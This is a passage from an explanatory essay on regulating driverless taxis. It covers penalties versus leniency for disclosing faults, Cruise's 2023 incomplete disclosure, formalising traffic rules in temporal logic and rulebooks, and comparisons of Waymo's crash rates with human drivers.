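The word "inadvertent" is harder to interpret. Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction*, a law firm's commentary, describes a pilot who lost the waiver even though the conduct was not deliberate. According to Rotor & Wing International, the leading precedent for many years was *Ferguson v. NTSB*, a 1982 federal appeal decision. The court reasoned that a person who turns suddenly and knocks over a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but a person who spills it by placing the cup on the edge of a table has not, because they chose to put it there, even if they did not mean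 to spill it.

It is hard to say which of these an illegal U-turn by a robotaxi resembles. If the car failed to see the sign, the turn looks like the sudden knock. If programmers let the car weigh illegal turns against saving time, as Lemley and Casey expect them to, the turn is like putting the cup on the edge.

Another FAA programme, described in *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016), fits a fleet better because it deals with companies that design and build aircraft. A company that discovers it may have broken the rules can tell the FAA, and the two work out together how to fix the problem. The guidance defines a "systemic" failure as one where similar, connected discrepancies appear across an organisation or occur frequently. Most repeated software faults in a fleet would fit that definition.

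### Does punishment keep faults hidden?

The argument for leniency is that punishment discourages people from reporting faults, and nobody can fix a fault that stays hidden, so regulators should soften the penalty for anyone who discloses one.

We can check the first step with a model like the one for fines. Suppose a company finds a fault that nobody outside knows about. If it reports the fault, it pays a sanction r. If it hides the fault, the regulator finds out with probability q and imposes a sanction H. A company that cares only about the expected cost will report the fault if

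r < qH

Say that r is $1 million, H is $2 million and q is 30%. Hiding the fault then costs $600,000 on average, so the company keeps quiet. The regulator could cut the sanction for a reported fault to $500,000, and the company would report it. But it could get the same result by raising the sanction for concealment to $4 million, because hiding the fault would then cost $1.2 million on average. It could also inspect more often and push q above 50%. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

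So even if punishment does discourage reporting, the regulator doesn't necessarily have to be more lenient. American aviation mostly lowers r. The British Act mostly raises H, through its criminal offences, and q, by letting the regulator apply for search warrants. The Commissions recommended that power, the UK Government reprinted the recommendation, and Parliament adopted it. Some leniency still makes sense, because very harsh penalties for concealment can frighten an employee who has already missed the reporting deadline into never reporting at all.

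The value of q also varies a lot between incidents. A company can hardly hide that its robotaxi ran a red light in front of a police officer, but if the car brakes late and misses a pedestrian by a few inches, the only record may be in the car's own data. Leniency yields the most information about such near misses, which never appear in an enforcement record.

The second step, that hidden faults stay unfixed, is weaker for a fleet than for pilots. If a pilot keeps a mistake secret, the airline and the FAA may never learn that a procedure is confusing. A robotaxi company that hides a fault from the regulator still knows about it and can repair it the same week. Concealment does prevent anyone else from checking the repair, stopping the cars in the meantime, or looking for the same fault at another company. Engineers who fear blame could still hide faults from their managers, but waiving a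 regulator's fine would do little about that.

### What Cruise left out

The best-known case of a robotaxi company disclosing too little involves Cruise, which General Motors owned. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

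Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began to brief officials. They planned to play the full video and let officials see the dragging for themselves. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, a poor internet connection interrupted the video in several meetings, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

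The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It gave two main reasons, which were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Other authorities followed:

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
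| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | September 2024 | $1.5 million and extra reporting duties |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine, with prosecution deferred |

The three fines total about $2.1 million, and all three were for Cruise's failures to disclose information. The suspension did far more damage because it ended the driverless service in San Francisco. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country within days, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

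This only partly fits the first step of the argument. Cruise had reason to fear the DMV, which had got it to halve its fleet two months earlier. But Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to officials and a preoccupation with correcting news reports that said Cruise had caused the original collision. A promise to waive fines would not have fixed any of those problems. The aviation rules would not have helped either, because they exclude accidents.

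The case also shows why concealment is dangerous. Cruise's driverless cars kept carrying passengers for the three weeks between the crash and the suspension. For much of that time, the DMV did not know that one of them had moved off with a person underneath it, so it couldn't judge whether another might do the same. Cruise repaired the fault in November 2023 with a software recall of 950 cars.

Other companies could draw two lessons from Cruise's experience. One is that concealment adds heavy penalties to the consequences of the crash itself. The other is that candour might not have saved Cruise's permits, since the DMV also considered the cars unsafe. A regulator that wants disclosure would therefore do better to state in advance how much a full and prompt account will count in a company's favour.

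### The record as leverage

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, sees value in the record that California's new notices create. Speedway Media paraphrases him as arguing that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but that a documented record lets the state's DMV act on patterns instead of isolated incidents. He added that the notices' effect on companies depends on how regulators use the information.

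In Becker's theory, a fine deters a violation if the expected fine exceeds the gain, whatever the company's size. Parking fines in San Francisco may fail that test. In an angry blog post, *Waymo Fines Really Just Billionaires Buying City Streets for Waymo Elites*, Ottenheimer (2026) calculates that the fines come to $1.96 per car per day for an assumed fleet of 1,200. Most car parks in the city would charge more than that.

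A record of violations can matter more than the fines because of who reads it. A parking department can't decide whether the fleet may operate, but, as the Daily Journal's *No box for robot* points out, a notice of noncompliance goes to the agency that controls the company's permit. In a statement that Jacobs quotes, the DMV warned that a permit is at risk if the manufacturer is "unable to remediate the issue".

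Even a few notices can reveal a pattern, because all the cars in a fleet may share a fault. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 U-turns a week and 50 are illegal. If police catch one in 100 of those, the DMV gets a notice about every two weeks. One notice could be a fluke or an officer's mistake. After six months the DMV would have about 13, and if ten of them involved the same kind of junction, it would have good grounds to ask the company why, though it couldn't calculate the rate of illegal turns from the notices alone.

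Another reason not to wait for proof from crashes is how long it would take. In *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, a presentation to San Francisco's transportation authority, Koopman (2023) estimated that proving a robotaxi's safety would take more than 100 million miles of driving. Each company had driven about 5 million in the city. Koopman was discussing safety claims, not penalties. But traffic violations are far more common than fatal crashes, so a regulator can see a pattern in them much sooner, though the pattern is useful only if the violations are related to danger.

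If any report a company volunteers could later count towards a permit restriction, the company has a reason to volunteer less, and the regulator may learn less as a result. Aviation rules deal with this problem by barring the FAA from using a pilot's confidential report to punish a violation, though the FAA can still punish violations it discovers itself. A robotaxi regulator could similarly hold police notices against a company while protecting the company's reports of near misses that nobody else saw.

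### Does leniency let companies off?

One worry is that a company that expects forgiveness has less reason to fix its cars. Peter Finn of the Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, raised this in August 2024, after legislators removed traffic tickets from the bill that created California's notices. He told Mission Local that ordinary Californians must wish they got "a courtesy note instead of an expensive ticket" when they made a mistake. Two years later, Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* made a similar point about well-financed companies accumulating parking tickets with few apparent consequences.

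Finn is right that reporting a fault is different from repairing it. Suppose a fault costs $500,000 to repair. If the regulator cancels the penalty as soon as the company reports the fault, the company can skip the repair and keep the money. The aviation waiver partly prevents this by making repeat offenders ineligible, but that condition would exclude a large fleet almost at once.

Supporters of graded sanctions reply that the regulator should forgive a fault only if the company fixes it. The regulator could waive the first penalty if the company explains the cause and completes the repair by a set date, and charge $2 million if the company misses that date. Repairing the fault would then be cheaper than leaving it. The British compliance notice works similarly, since a company that meets the deadline may pay nothing, while one that ignores it faces a fine that can grow every day.

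Graded sanctions can be slow, though. If a fault saves the company $10,000 a day and the regulator allows 60 days at each of three stages before it suspends the permit, the company can gain $1.8 million by waiting until the last day to fix the fault. That delay may be tolerable if the cars are stopping in loading bays, but if they are passing stopped school buses, the regulator should be able to skip the early stages and take them off the affected routes while the company works on the repair. The company would still have a reason to be candid, because it would get its routes back sooner if it helped the regulator understand the fault.

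## The case for writing traffic law into the software

Fines and safety reports both come after a violation. Some computer scientists would rather give the car the rules before it drives, so that it doesn't have to learn them from its violations. In *No More Traffic Tickets*, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) say that traffic rules are currently scattered through a car's software, often only implicitly. They want one explicit, central set of rules, and formal methods (mathematical techniques for checking that software does what it should) to ensure that the car follows them. They claim that a company could then fully control whether its cars obey the rules, except where other road users break them first.

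Many driving systems instead learn by imitating human drivers. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), which introduces a simulator test of whether driving systems obey traffic signs, points out that these systems learn the rules only implicitly. The recordings they learn from also contain too few of the awkward cases in which a particular rule matters.

### How a red light becomes a formula

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated German junction rules into a form that a computer can check. They used traffic regulations, court decisions, legal commentaries and feedback from lawyers to write each rule as a precise sentence. They then broke each sentence into predicates, which are statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the car is in the junction". They joined the predicates in temporal logic, a notation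 for statements about what happens over time.

For a car that is going straight on, and leaving out yellow lights, their red-light rule comes to this:

G( going straight ∧ at red light ⇒ ¬in junction ∧ ¬passing stop line )

- G ("globally") means that whatever is in the brackets must hold at every moment
- ∧ means "and"
- ¬ means "not"
- ⇒ means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true too"

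The formula says that at every moment, if the car is going straight on and its light is red, it must not be in the junction or passing the stop line. "Passing stop line" means that the line is in front of the car now and will not be at the next moment. A computer can test the formula by stepping through a recording of the drive.

The full rule also bans crossing on yellow if the car could have stopped without braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, a car braking that hard needs about 24 metres to stop. If the light turns yellow when the car is 30 metres away, it has to stop, but at 20 metres it may carry on. The researchers chose this braking limit, and a different limit would change the 24-metre cutoff.

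### How close is too close?

Two years earlier, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, had done the same for German motorways. Their rule on following distance, slightly abbreviated, is:

G( same lane ∧ other car in front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s](other car starts to cut in) ⇒ safe distance )

The new symbol, O ("once"), means that something happened at least once in the past, and the square brackets limit this to the last three seconds. The car must therefore keep a safe distance from the car in front, but has three seconds to fall back if that car has just cut in.

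The safe distance is the gap that would prevent a crash if the car in front suddenly braked as hard as it could:

d = v²/2a − w²/2b + vt

Here v is the speed of the car behind and a is its hardest braking, so v²/2a is the distance it needs to stop once it is braking. The second term, w²/2b, is the same distance for the car in front, which has speed w and hardest braking b. The last term, vt, is the distance the car behind travels during its reaction time t. Maierhofer and colleagues set a to 10 metres per second squared, b to 10.5 and t to 0.3 seconds. If both cars are doing 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11.1 metres. A driver who takes one second to react would need about 32 metres.

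The researchers' checker reported only whether a car had kept or broken a rule. That is enough to count violations, but it doesn't distinguish a car that is ten centimetres too close from one that is ten metres too close. A robustness score is positive if the car kept the rule and negative if it broke it, and the size of the score shows by how much. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) uses such scores to turn legal rules into numbers for planning.

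For following distance, the simplest score is the actual gap minus the safe one. In the example, a 15-metre gap scores +3.9 and an 8-metre gap scores −3.1. Since G requires the rule to hold at every moment, the score for a whole drive is its lowest score at any moment. A car that scores +3.9, +0.9, −3.1 and +1.9 at four successive moments gets −3.1 overall. For the red light, the score could be how far short of the stop line the front bumper stops, so half a metre short scores +0.5 and two metres past scores −2.

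Taking the lowest value ignores how long a violation lasts, so a car that strays half a metre over a lane marking for one second gets the same score as one that stays there for a minute. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a score that combines the size of a violation with its duration. Distance alone can also mislead before a violation happens, since a car ten metres from a red light is much more likely to run it at 50 km/h than at walking pace. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) addresses this with a score that rises with the probability that the car will obey the rule.

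### What the formulas found on a German motorway

Maierhofer and colleagues tested their motorway rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from drone footage of ordinary German traffic. Each recording lasted only several seconds.

| Rule | Share of vehicles that kept it |
|---|---|
| Safe following distance | 63% |
| Speed limits | 78% |
| No unnecessary braking | 95% |
| All the rules tested together | 37% |

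This is a good argument for writing the rules into the software. A system that learned to drive by imitating these motorists would learn to tailgate, and nothing in the recordings would mark tailgating as wrong. The formula detects the violation without police, and it assumes a reaction time of only 0.3 seconds, which is lenient toward a human driver.

Unlike a traffic officer, a formal checker flags every violation. No police force could stop 63% of the cars on a motorway, so police concentrate on the violations they consider worst. In simulated traffic with randomly behaving cars, Maierhofer and colleagues found that about 18% of vehicles broke the red-light rule, mostly because they stopped slightly too late. A robustness score would distinguish those cars from one that drove straight through the light.

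### Passing a stopped lorry

Sometimes a car can't obey every rule. Suppose a lorry has broken down in the car's lane, and the line between the lanes is solid. The car can wait behind the lorry, perhaps for an hour, or cross the line.

The best-known way to settle such conflicts is the rulebook, described in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed it and used it on the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, and the rules are ordered by priority, though some can be left unranked against each other. If nobody has decided whether keeping behind a solid line matters more than making progress, for example, the rulebook doesn't determine whether the car should wait or cross. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, uses the same framework.

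Halder and colleagues rank every rule, and they work through a case much like the lorry example. Avoiding a collision comes first, then making progress, then staying in the lane. They compare five possible manoeuvres by giving each one a violation score for each rule. Zero means the car kept the rule, and higher scores are worse, unlike with robustness.

| Manoeuvre | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane |
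|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pass further out without returning | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Stay in the lane behind the vehicle | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The planner compares manoeuvres column by column, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. The first column rules out the collision, leaving four manoeuvres. The second rules out staying behind the vehicle, and on the third, passing and returning to the lane ranks best. Crossing the line is still a violation, but it is the smallest one available under that order.

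If we swap the last two rules, so that staying in the lane matters more than progress, the same method makes the car wait until somebody tows the lorry away. We can't work out from the logic which order is right. A company that chooses the first order has decided that its cars will sometimes break the law on solid lines, and a regulator may want a say in that decision. Halder and colleagues suggest that a safety operator or an automated checker should approve each deliberate violation, and that without approval the car should fall back on a manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

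The usual alternative to ranking is to multiply each violation by a weight and add up the results. Suppose the weights are 3 for a collision, 5 for lack of progress and 1 for leaving the lane, and oncoming traffic makes it impossible to pass. Waiting then costs 5 × 5 = 25, while hitting the lorry costs 3 + 4 × 5 = 23, so the car hits the lorry. A collision weight above 5 would fix this case, but a longer wait could bring the problem back. (The same thing can happen in reinforcement learning, as Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out.)

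A strict ranking has a different problem, because a trivial difference on an important rule can override a huge difference on a lesser one. For example, a planner might leave its lane by a metre to avoid slightly exceeding the speed limit. Halder and colleagues avoid this by sorting violations into bands. Exceeding the limit by 0.5 km/h or 1 km/h could fall into the same band, while exceeding it by 10 km/h would fall into a higher one.

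### Using the penalty schedule without enforcing it

If a planner does use weights, someone has to choose them, and one option is to copy them from the penalty schedule.

Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, built some of what is needed to write traffic law into software. They translated the rules on junctions in the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, into Logical English, a restricted form of English that converts into the programming language Prolog. One of their rules reads almost like ordinary prose: a vehicle potentially violates the rule on entering a junction if it has a red light and has not stopped.

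They then put simulated cars, ambulances and pedestrians on three roads with two junctions. Software monitors, standing in for cameras or police, watched for potential violations. A second program, the validator, checked whether the vehicle had permission to do what it did. An ordinary car that ran a red light committed a punishable violation, but an ambulance that did so had a legitimate reason, so its violation was "mitigated" and carried no penalty.

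Sartor and colleagues quoted a penalty of £100 and three licence points for failing to comply with a traffic sign, but they did not show the step from a punishable violation to that penalty. Their simulated cars did not use the £100 to decide how to drive, and the sensors were assumed to be always right. They showed that a program can apply a traffic rule and one of its exceptions, but did not test whether penalties make good weights.

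Suppose that a robotaxi's time is worth £18 an hour, so a five-second halt at a stop sign costs 2.5p. If the fine for ignoring the sign is £100 and police catch one offence in 10,000, the expected fine is 1p, and a company that cares only about money would rather ignore the sign. But if the planner's weights add a £100 penalty for every ignored stop sign, whether or not police see it, the car will in principle stop every time, as if the detection probability were 100%.

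Using fines as weights is a problem under Becker's rule, because the fine already includes a multiplier for the violations that police miss. A planner misses none of the violations it can predict, so its penalty for each one should reflect only the harm. If police catch one in 100 violations and the legislature followed Becker, the published fine is 100 times too high as a weight. This would matter little at a stop sign, where we want the car to stop anyway, but it might keep the car from stopping illegally to let a sick passenger out.

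The schedule has other gaps. A car has no licence, so the programmer must decide how much weight to give three licence points. The £100 fine is the same whether the car crosses the line at walking pace or at full speed, although multiplying it by a robustness score could help. Only some of the Highway Code's rules carry penalties. Rules that use the word "must" are tied directly to offences, while most of the others describe what a good driver should do, such as taking extra care. The fines also may not rank offences by danger.

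One compromise is to rank groups of rules strictly and use weights only within each group. Halder and colleagues describe an earlier planner that did this. The schedule could then help a car choose between two minor parking offences, but no number of parking fines could outweigh hitting a pedestrian.

### Vague words and missing exceptions

The legal scholar Henry Prakken set out the main difficulties in a case study of Dutch traffic law, *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017). They are vague terms, exceptions, conflicts between rules, changes in the law and the need for common sense. Ranking the rules deals with some of the conflicts, and a central set of rules should be easier to update than rules scattered through the code, but vagueness and exceptions are harder to handle.

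German motorway law lets a car overtake on the right in some kinds of slow traffic, such as congestion, if it goes only slightly faster than the cars on its left. To put this rule into numbers, Maierhofer and colleagues defined congestion as at least three vehicles ahead in the lane doing no more than 10 km/h, and "slightly" faster as less than 20 km/h faster. These are sensible choices, but a court could decide that 19 km/h was too much.

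Supporters reply that the law is vague for a reason that doesn't apply to automated cars. Courts have to judge human drivers on poor evidence, so exact limits would be of little use. An automated car records the traffic around it and can measure its speed and distances precisely. This argument is convincing for following distance but less so for a word like "reasonable". Legislatures often use such words because they can't foresee every situation, and better evidence doesn't change that.

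It still seems possible to formalise much of traffic law. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) includes a report from a project in which a vehicle manufacturer, a law firm and a software company formalised 111 German rules for motorway driving. The lawyers clarified the terms where they could, and the team tested some of the rules on simulated traffic.

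A badly chosen threshold can create violations that no officer would recognise. Maierhofer and colleagues required cars to stand still for three seconds at a stop sign, so a driver who stopped completely for two seconds would fail. About 90% of the vehicles they recorded complied, but most of those never passed a stop sign. The researchers attribute the failures to drivers who rolled through slowly or stopped on or just past the line.

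Exceptions are a problem because nobody can list them all. The German junction rules exempt a car turning right at a green arrow sign, but they leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and police hand signals. A car that followed the formula would stay where it was even if an officer waved it through a red light. The programmer can add an exception for police officers, but then a road worker with a flag needs one too. A ranking helps because it lets the car choose the least bad violation without an exception for every situation, provided it can recognise the situation it is in.

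### Rules that people routinely break

An officer who sees a car cross a solid line to pass a lorry may well do nothing. Sartor and colleagues give the example of a driver who escapes a speeding penalty by explaining that there was a medical emergency. In practice, then, the law is somewhat more lenient for human drivers than its text, and a car programmed with only the text could be a nuisance.

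Companies can't just copy this leniency. They would have to decide in advance to let every car cross the line, and that decision would leave a written record that a lawyer could produce after a crash. It would be safer for everyone if the regulator published the exceptions it would accept, such as crossing a solid line at low speed to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming.

Speeding is the most common case. More than a fifth of the vehicles in the German motorway test broke the speed rules, so a car that always obeys them will often have faster traffic behind it. The written law, at least as Maierhofer and colleagues formalise it, gives little support to the view that the car should match the speed of that traffic. Their rule against obstructing traffic compares the car's speed with the speed it is allowed to do, so a car driving at the limit can't break it. They also argue that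 automated cars react faster than people and can obey the rules without necessarily disrupting traffic. An impatient human driver may still tailgate an automated car, but that driver would be breaking the law.

### Can a language model translate the law?

All of this takes lawyers and engineers a lot of work, and every country has its own traffic code. *TR2MTL* (2024) describes a way to translate traffic rules into temporal logic using a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Sartor and colleagues also hope to automate part of the work, with human experts checking the results.

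The checking matters because a translation can look right and still be wrong. The stop-sign rule requires the car to have stood still throughout a three-second period. If a model left out the G that covers those three seconds, the formula would accept a car that had stopped for only an instant. Even a model that translated 95% of rules correctly would get five or six wrong in a set of 111, and someone would have to check every rule to find them.

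A good test would therefore run each translated formula on scenes where lawyers agree on the answer, including some that barely break the rule. Maierhofer and colleagues built such scenes by hand for their junction rules, because ordinary traffic might never produce the situations they needed. Counting how many formulas resemble an expert's version would be much less useful, since one missing symbol can change what the car is allowed to do.

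### What the car cannot check for itself

A car can check its driving only against what it perceived, so a company may need penalties to learn about violations its cars missed, even if it has written every rule correctly. Suppose the car in San Bruno had a formula banning U-turns wherever a sign forbids them, but its cameras missed the sign. The car would log the turn as lawful, and the company could search its whole fleet for negative robustness scores without finding it, even though the two officers saw it at once.

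A police notice would let engineers work out what had failed. They could add the sign missing from the recording by hand and run the formula again. If the score turned negative, the formula was right and the fault lay in the cameras or the map. If it stayed positive, either the formula or the police were wrong. If the original log already showed a negative score, the car had broken the rule even though its software had registered the violation, so the engineers should check how the software ranks its priorities.

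Such a company learns the most from notices that contradict its own logs. If it receives 13 notices in six months and has already found ten of the violations itself, its engineers should start with the other three.

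## The case for judging automated driving by its crashes

Fines, police notices and formal rules all deal with violations, but many people in the robotaxi industry would rather count crashes. Traffic rules exist mainly to keep people from getting hurt, so on this view a company whose cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers is doing well, even if the cars make some illegal U-turns. Waymo describes its record this way, estimating that its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days.

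Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, made a similar argument in a statement reported by Smart Cities Dive. He said the technology should be judged by data from millions of miles of driving rather than by "a single viral video".

Violations can be a poor measure of harm. A car that crosses a solid line to give a cyclist more room breaks a rule but probably lowers the risk. Following every rule also doesn't guarantee that a car will avoid a child who runs out from behind a van. Crashes are harder to miss than violations, and since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report them. States also record human drivers' crashes and estimate their mileage, so automated cars' crash rates can be compared with people's, but nobody knows the human rate for violations such as illegal U-turns.

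### What Waymo's own researchers found

The latest peer-reviewed comparison is *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. All four authors work at Waymo. They compared the company's crashes in the federal reports, over 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, with human crashes in the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

| Crash outcome | Waymo compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
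|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

Even the least favourable end of each interval is a large reduction.

The researchers built the human benchmark from state crash and mileage records for 2023. They added traffic data from the company Inrix to estimate how much people drive at each hour, because human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. on weekdays were two to five times the average. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026), a reprint of a company blog post, reports that people do about 1.5% of their driving overnight and that Waymo's share is about four times as large.

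Suppose people crash once per million miles by day and four times per million overnight. If they drive 1.5% of their miles overnight, they average 1.045 crashes per million miles. If they drove 6% overnight, as Waymo does, they would average 1.18, so a fair benchmark for Waymo is about 13% higher. Scanlon and colleagues adjusted for location as well as time, and found that human drivers with Waymo's mix of miles would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population.

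This adjustment helps Waymo, but even without the largest multiplier, the reduction in injury crashes is still about 69%. It is harder to decide which drivers belong in the benchmark. Late-night traffic includes drunk drivers, and a sober taxi driver would set a higher standard. An earlier study of San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), found that automated cars with human supervisors crashed about as often as Uber drivers but less often than human drivers in two other estimates.

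Waymo's newer figures are better still. On its online safety hub, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, the company claims 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than its benchmark, 82% fewer with airbag deployments and 82% fewer with any injury. Waymo uses methods from peer-reviewed papers and publishes its data, but it updates the results itself. The benchmark adjusts for location but not for time of day.

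### What outsiders found in the federal data

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, reports the results. The researchers read the crash narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

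The two approaches disagree most about San Francisco:

| San Francisco | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's hub | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% lower |

The hub's human rate is more than five times as high. It includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from location, since Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo does better on both measures, but the "90%" figure depends on the choice of benchmark.

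Empty cars explain part of the injury gap. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo, so there were fewer people who could be hurt. Airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty, so the large reduction in airbag crashes suggests that empty cars aren't the whole explanation.

The IIHS study still relied on Waymo for its mileage and on the companies for their accounts of the crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, did not need mileage data because the paper compared only types of crash. In a rear-end crash between two human drivers, one strikes and the other is struck, so human drivers as a group strike as often as they are struck. Driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. This ratio would make them look safer than they are if their abrupt braking caused more cars to hit them, but Jang found no sign of that in the rear-end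 data.

Jang also showed why the companies' crash narratives should be read with care. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but a language model identified it as such from the narratives in only seven. Jang therefore used the contact points.

### Why 536 crashes out of 572 says so little

By 19 November 2026, California's public crash dashboard listed 572 crashes involving automated vehicles that year, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Waymo's cars were in 536 of them, or 94%. How Waymo's crash rate compares with its rivals' depends on its share of the automated miles. Its rate would be less than a third of theirs if it drove 98% of those miles, but nearly four times theirs if it drove 80%.

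We can roughly estimate Waymo's crash rate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the share of Waymo's miles in each city up to December 2025. Subtracting those miles from the hub's June totals leaves about 58 million miles in California in the first half of 2026. At the same pace, Waymo would have driven a little over 100 million miles there between the start of the year and 19 November, which works out to about five crashes per million miles.

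That is higher than the human rate of 4.06, but the two rates cover different kinds of crashes. California has long required companies to report crashes with any property damage, however small. Teoh and colleagues judged only 18% of Waymo's reported crashes serious enough that a person might have called the police. Applying the same share here would leave about one crash per million miles.

Another common mistake is to compare crashes per mile with crashed vehicles per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company's rate counts its crashed vehicles, so the human rate must count crashed vehicles too. Otherwise a robotaxi that crashes as often as a person will seem to crash up to twice as often.

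The dashboard count does not show who was at fault either. Teoh and colleagues considered Waymo's car the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in five more. Fleet growth also makes counts hard to compare over time. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars, but its crash rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

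### How many miles without a death are enough?

People care most about deaths, but deaths are so rare that even a good record is weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, if a fleet drives n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident only that its death rate is below about 3/n per mile.

Suppose each mile carries the same small chance p of a death, and a fleet drives n miles without one. The probability of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

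(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a fleet makes 1,000 trips without a crash, the result shows with 95% confidence that its crash rate is below about three per 1,000 trips, but not that the rate is zero.

American drivers have had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its rate is no higher, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death, the figure given by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). A single death, whoever was at fault, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

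Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but the hub doesn't report deaths separately, and Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to test for a difference in the death rate. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers in their data would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so a fleet with the same rate would have had a one in three chance of having none.

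For less severe outcomes, 271.3 million miles is plenty. The crash counts below follow from the hub's percentages, and the expected number of deaths from the national rate:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Can the mileage settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 crashes | About 180 | Yes |
| Airbag deployment | About 440 crashes | About 80 | Yes |
| Serious or fatal injury | About 58 crashes | 3 | Yes for the fleet as a whole, but not for one software release |
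| Death | About 3 deaths | Not reported separately | No |

These results apply to Waymo on surface streets in five metropolitan areas. They don't show how Waymo will perform in a city with snow, or how safe another company's cars are. Death rates also differ between cities. Awan reports that drivers in Memphis have fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. In a city with a third of the national death rate, the 275 million miles would become about 825 million.

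### The software changes before the crash data arrive

Crashes are a lagging indicator, meaning they measure harm after it has happened. A leading indicator, such as near misses or hard braking, changes earlier and gives a company time to act. It must be common enough to measure quickly and must also predict the harm.

In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo explained that it needs fewer miles to measure minor collisions than severe ones because minor collisions happen far more often. About 6 million miles were enough to detect moderate or large changes in the rate of minor events, and Waymo used those rates to track whether its software was improving. Traffic violations could serve as another leading indicator if they correlate with crashes.

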